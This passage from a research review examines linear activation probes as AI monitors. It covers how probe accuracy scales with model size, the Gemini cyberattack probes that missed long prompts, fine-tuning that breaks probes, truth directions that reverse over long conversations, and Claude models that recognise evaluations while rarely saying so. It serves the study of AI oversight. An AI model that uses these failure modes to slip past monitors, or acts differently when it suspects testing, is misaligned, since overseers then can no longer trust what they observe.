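Controlling for format doesn't restore the trend with size. On Devbunova's prompts, Nayan and colleagues found best-layer AUROCs between .63 and .75 for ten Gemma models, with no steady rise from 1 to 12 billion parameters.

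More recent work also found weak transfer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted when a model would produce a marker. The best had a median AUROC of .661 across four benchmarks. Directions derived from contrasting examples had medians between .45 and .56, although one of them reached .931 on a single benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have been misleading.

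### The arithmetic of extrapolation

Suppose a probe starts with an AUROC of 0.90 and gains 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters. It would reach the maximum of 1 after two increases, so the gain must eventually shrink, even if the representation keeps improving at the same rate.

The table extends the same first two points under three different assumptions. In the second column, AUROC rises by 0.05 at each step. In the third, the scores of harmful and harmless cases are normally distributed, and each step moves their means further apart by the same number of standard deviations. In the last, each step halves the remaining error, 1 − AUROC.

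| Size relative to the first model | Constant gain in AUROC | Constant gain in separation | Error halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .900 | .900 | .900 |
| 10 | .950 | .950 | .950 |
| 100 | 1.000 | .978 | .975 |
| 1,000 | 1.050 | .991 | .988 |

All three curves fit the first two models perfectly, so we can't use these data to choose between the curves. The differences matter for a monitor. A perfect AUROC would let it catch every harmful case without a false alarm. Under the normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of .978 would flag about 6% of harmless cases at a threshold that catches 90% of harmful ones.

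A rising power law for the distance from 0.5 has the same problem, because that distance can't exceed 0.5. The steering curve fitted to three LLaMA-2 models fails for small models instead, where it gives impossibly large effects.

Small samples add uncertainty even within the range of the data. The 12-model deception study by Nordby, Pais and Parrack found a correlation of 0.81 between AUROC and size. A standard way to calculate an interval uses Fisher's transformation,

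z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.81 and n = 12, z is 1.127 and its standard error is 0.333. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives values from 0.474 to 1.780. Converted back, these give a 95% interval for the correlation from about 0.44 to 0.94. Size could therefore explain anywhere from 19% to 89% of the variation between models.

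This calculation treats the 12 models as independent observations. Models from one family share much of their design and training data, so they provide less information than 12 independent models would. If they provided only as much information as six independent models, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.98.

Predicting a new model is harder than estimating the average trend. If x is the logarithm of size and s is the typical distance of a model from the fitted line, the standard error of a prediction at x₀ is

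s √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²].

The last term grows as x₀ moves away from the average size in the sample. For example, 12 models might be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range of sizes, with a gain of 5 points per tenfold increase and a correlation of 0.81. For a model ten times larger than the largest of them, the 95% interval would extend about 7.7 points on either side of the prediction, while the expected gain over the largest model is only 5 points. Even this interval assumes that the line stays straight and that the new model resembles the old ones.

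### Size, training and capability

Developers train frontier models differently from older open models, and differences in training can matter more than differences in size. Nayan and colleagues also asked models directly whether conversations came from tests. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, as much as making a model 5 to 270 times larger would at that rate. Turning on a reasoning mode made no reliable difference.

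These figures show that larger models answered somewhat more accurately whether a conversation was a test. The probe scores of the same models showed no trend with size, so the direction found from the artificial examples did not separate tests from other conversations any better in larger models. Across models, the correlation between answer scores and probe scores was only −0.11.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters or the parameters it uses for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters might use only 50 billion per token, a 20-fold difference, or about 1.3 tenfold increases. If AUROC rises by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size, the choice of measure changes the predicted AUROC by 0.065. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture-of-experts design makes trends across model families harder to establish.

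Measured capability avoids the problem of counting parameters, and developers publish benchmark scores for closed models. It also predicted lie-detector performance across 31 open models better than size did within several families. But if two models have the same benchmark score, only one may have had the training that affects a given concept. Benchmarks also have ceilings, so small score differences near the top can hide large differences between models.

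*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that existing probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, but often failed after fine-tuning. The signal usually remained after the update, but the old direction no longer matched it. A concept might therefore still be linear in the updated model even though a probe trained on the earlier version misses it.

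### Probes on Gemini and Claude

Researchers with access to a frontier model can test it directly instead of extrapolating. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that hid an attack request in computer code. The dataset of test prompts was built to approach Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activation by a vector and averages the results over the prompt. The table compares this probe with other designs.

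| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose the 1,000 tokens of an attack each score 5, while 899,000 tokens of harmless code each score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

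Taking a moving average of the token scores and keeping the highest value caught most of the attacks the probe had missed on long prompts, even though it still scored each token linearly. Those misses were therefore not evidence that Gemini represents attacks nonlinearly. But a longer prompt gives the moving average more chances to reach a high value by accident, so this method also flagged far more harmless prompts.

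Attention probes learn which tokens to weight most. The ones tested here also contained a small neural network, so their better results could come from the weighting, the nonlinearity or both. Training one on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A probe that restricted attention to windows of ten tokens performed nearly as well without any long training examples.

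The linear baseline may also have been poorly trained. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 across nine datasets, while a logistic regression from earlier work had 0.95 and their best nonlinear probe had 0.98. They suspect that they had tuned their training settings for larger probes. Replacing their linear probe with the logistic regression, which is also linear, cuts the gap between linear and nonlinear probes from 0.17 to 0.03, so most of the apparent nonlinearity came from how they fitted the linear probe.

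The Gemini experiments show that probes can be useful on a deployed frontier system. They don't show a trend with size, because the researchers probed the activations of only one Gemini model. The researchers also used larger Gemini models to classify prompts, but they used those models' written answers rather than their activations.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Anthropic researchers Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) studied factual beliefs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models, by training it on artificial documents that treated false claims as true. Such experiments can help separate a model's beliefs from the facts, because the researchers know which beliefs they tried to change.

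*Believe It or Not*, a follow-up by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), used linear truth probes and other tests to examine whether models represent implanted facts like genuine knowledge. The researchers concluded that training on artificial documents often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs. A truth probe that labels an implanted falsehood as true could therefore be correctly detecting what the model believes, but its output would not be a safe check on whether the model's information is accurate. Testing the same implanted facts at several model sizes would show whether larger models integrate them more fully, which can't be determined from one size of Claude.

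### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Long inputs can also change what a direction represents. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured the separation with

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

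where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the incorrect one. A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the direction has reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues easily produced the reversal by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it a few wrong answers. The result suggested that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was correct. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to find a direction that tracked correctness in both settings.

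The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model made increasingly extravagant claims about chakras (spiritual centres in some religious traditions). By the end, incorrect answers about the conversation's subject scored higher than correct ones, while scores for basic science questions remained largely stable. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%.

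Replaying a conversation written by another system had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma itself, but science-fiction stories on unusual subjects had much less. In a scripted argument between two models, the direction switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues think the representation adapts to the role the model is playing, which fits these results better than a lasting change in its knowledge.

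The change was larger in bigger models. The direction clearly reversed in the 27B model and somewhat more weakly in the 12B model, but there was little reliable change at 4B. The researchers can't separate the effect of size from the 4B model's weaker ability to follow a long conversation. The margin also depends on the scale of each probe's scores, so its sign is easier to compare between models than its magnitude.

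A reversed direction isn't evidence that larger models are less linear, because a strongly negative margin still means that a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones, with the labels swapped. Transfer from isolated questions to a conversation does decline. A model can become more sensitive to context while each concept remains easy to read within a given context, as in Kumar's larger Gemma models, where probes failed on new writing styles.

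Such a reversal can also affect interventions. Adding a certain direction normally made Gemma answer "yes" more often. It had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation, but its usual effect after the one about consciousness. So a steering vector that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

### What outsiders can't test

Without access to a model's weights or activations, outsiders can study only what it writes and any token probabilities the developer provides. They can ask a model whether it recognises a test, but its answers may not match what it represents. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked directly, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it spontaneously disclosed that awareness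 in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so the two measures suggest opposite trends in awareness.

Newer models don't always mention tests less than their immediate predecessors, and comparisons between product lines are harder to interpret. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found less unprompted evaluation awareness in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can't tell whether size contributed to this difference without the models' parameter counts and training details.

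A probe could help determine whether a model that doesn't mention being tested still represents the difference between tests and real use. On six open models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found almost no correlation between a probe's score for a prompt and whether the model's response mentioned a test (below 0.19 in magnitude at every layer). But the judge that scored responses for such mentions gave at least 93.9% of them the lowest score, which left little variation to predict, and the probe may have detected format rather than awareness. Outsiders can investigate these explanations by changing the probe's training data, but only if the model is open.

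Outside researchers can't compare linear with nonlinear probes at every layer of a closed model, check whether a direction exists in an untrained copy, or follow it through training. They also can't intervene on activations to test whether the model uses the direction. Open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters allow all of these tests except those that need unpublished checkpoints. These tests can show whether a trend continues at large sizes, but a closed model with a different training recipe may still depart from it.

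A developer could test a forecast without releasing weights. It could choose the prompts, layers and probe-fitting method in advance, publish a predicted score for its next model, and let an outside group check the result. This would show whether the trend holds for a new model, which fitting a curve to existing models can't show.
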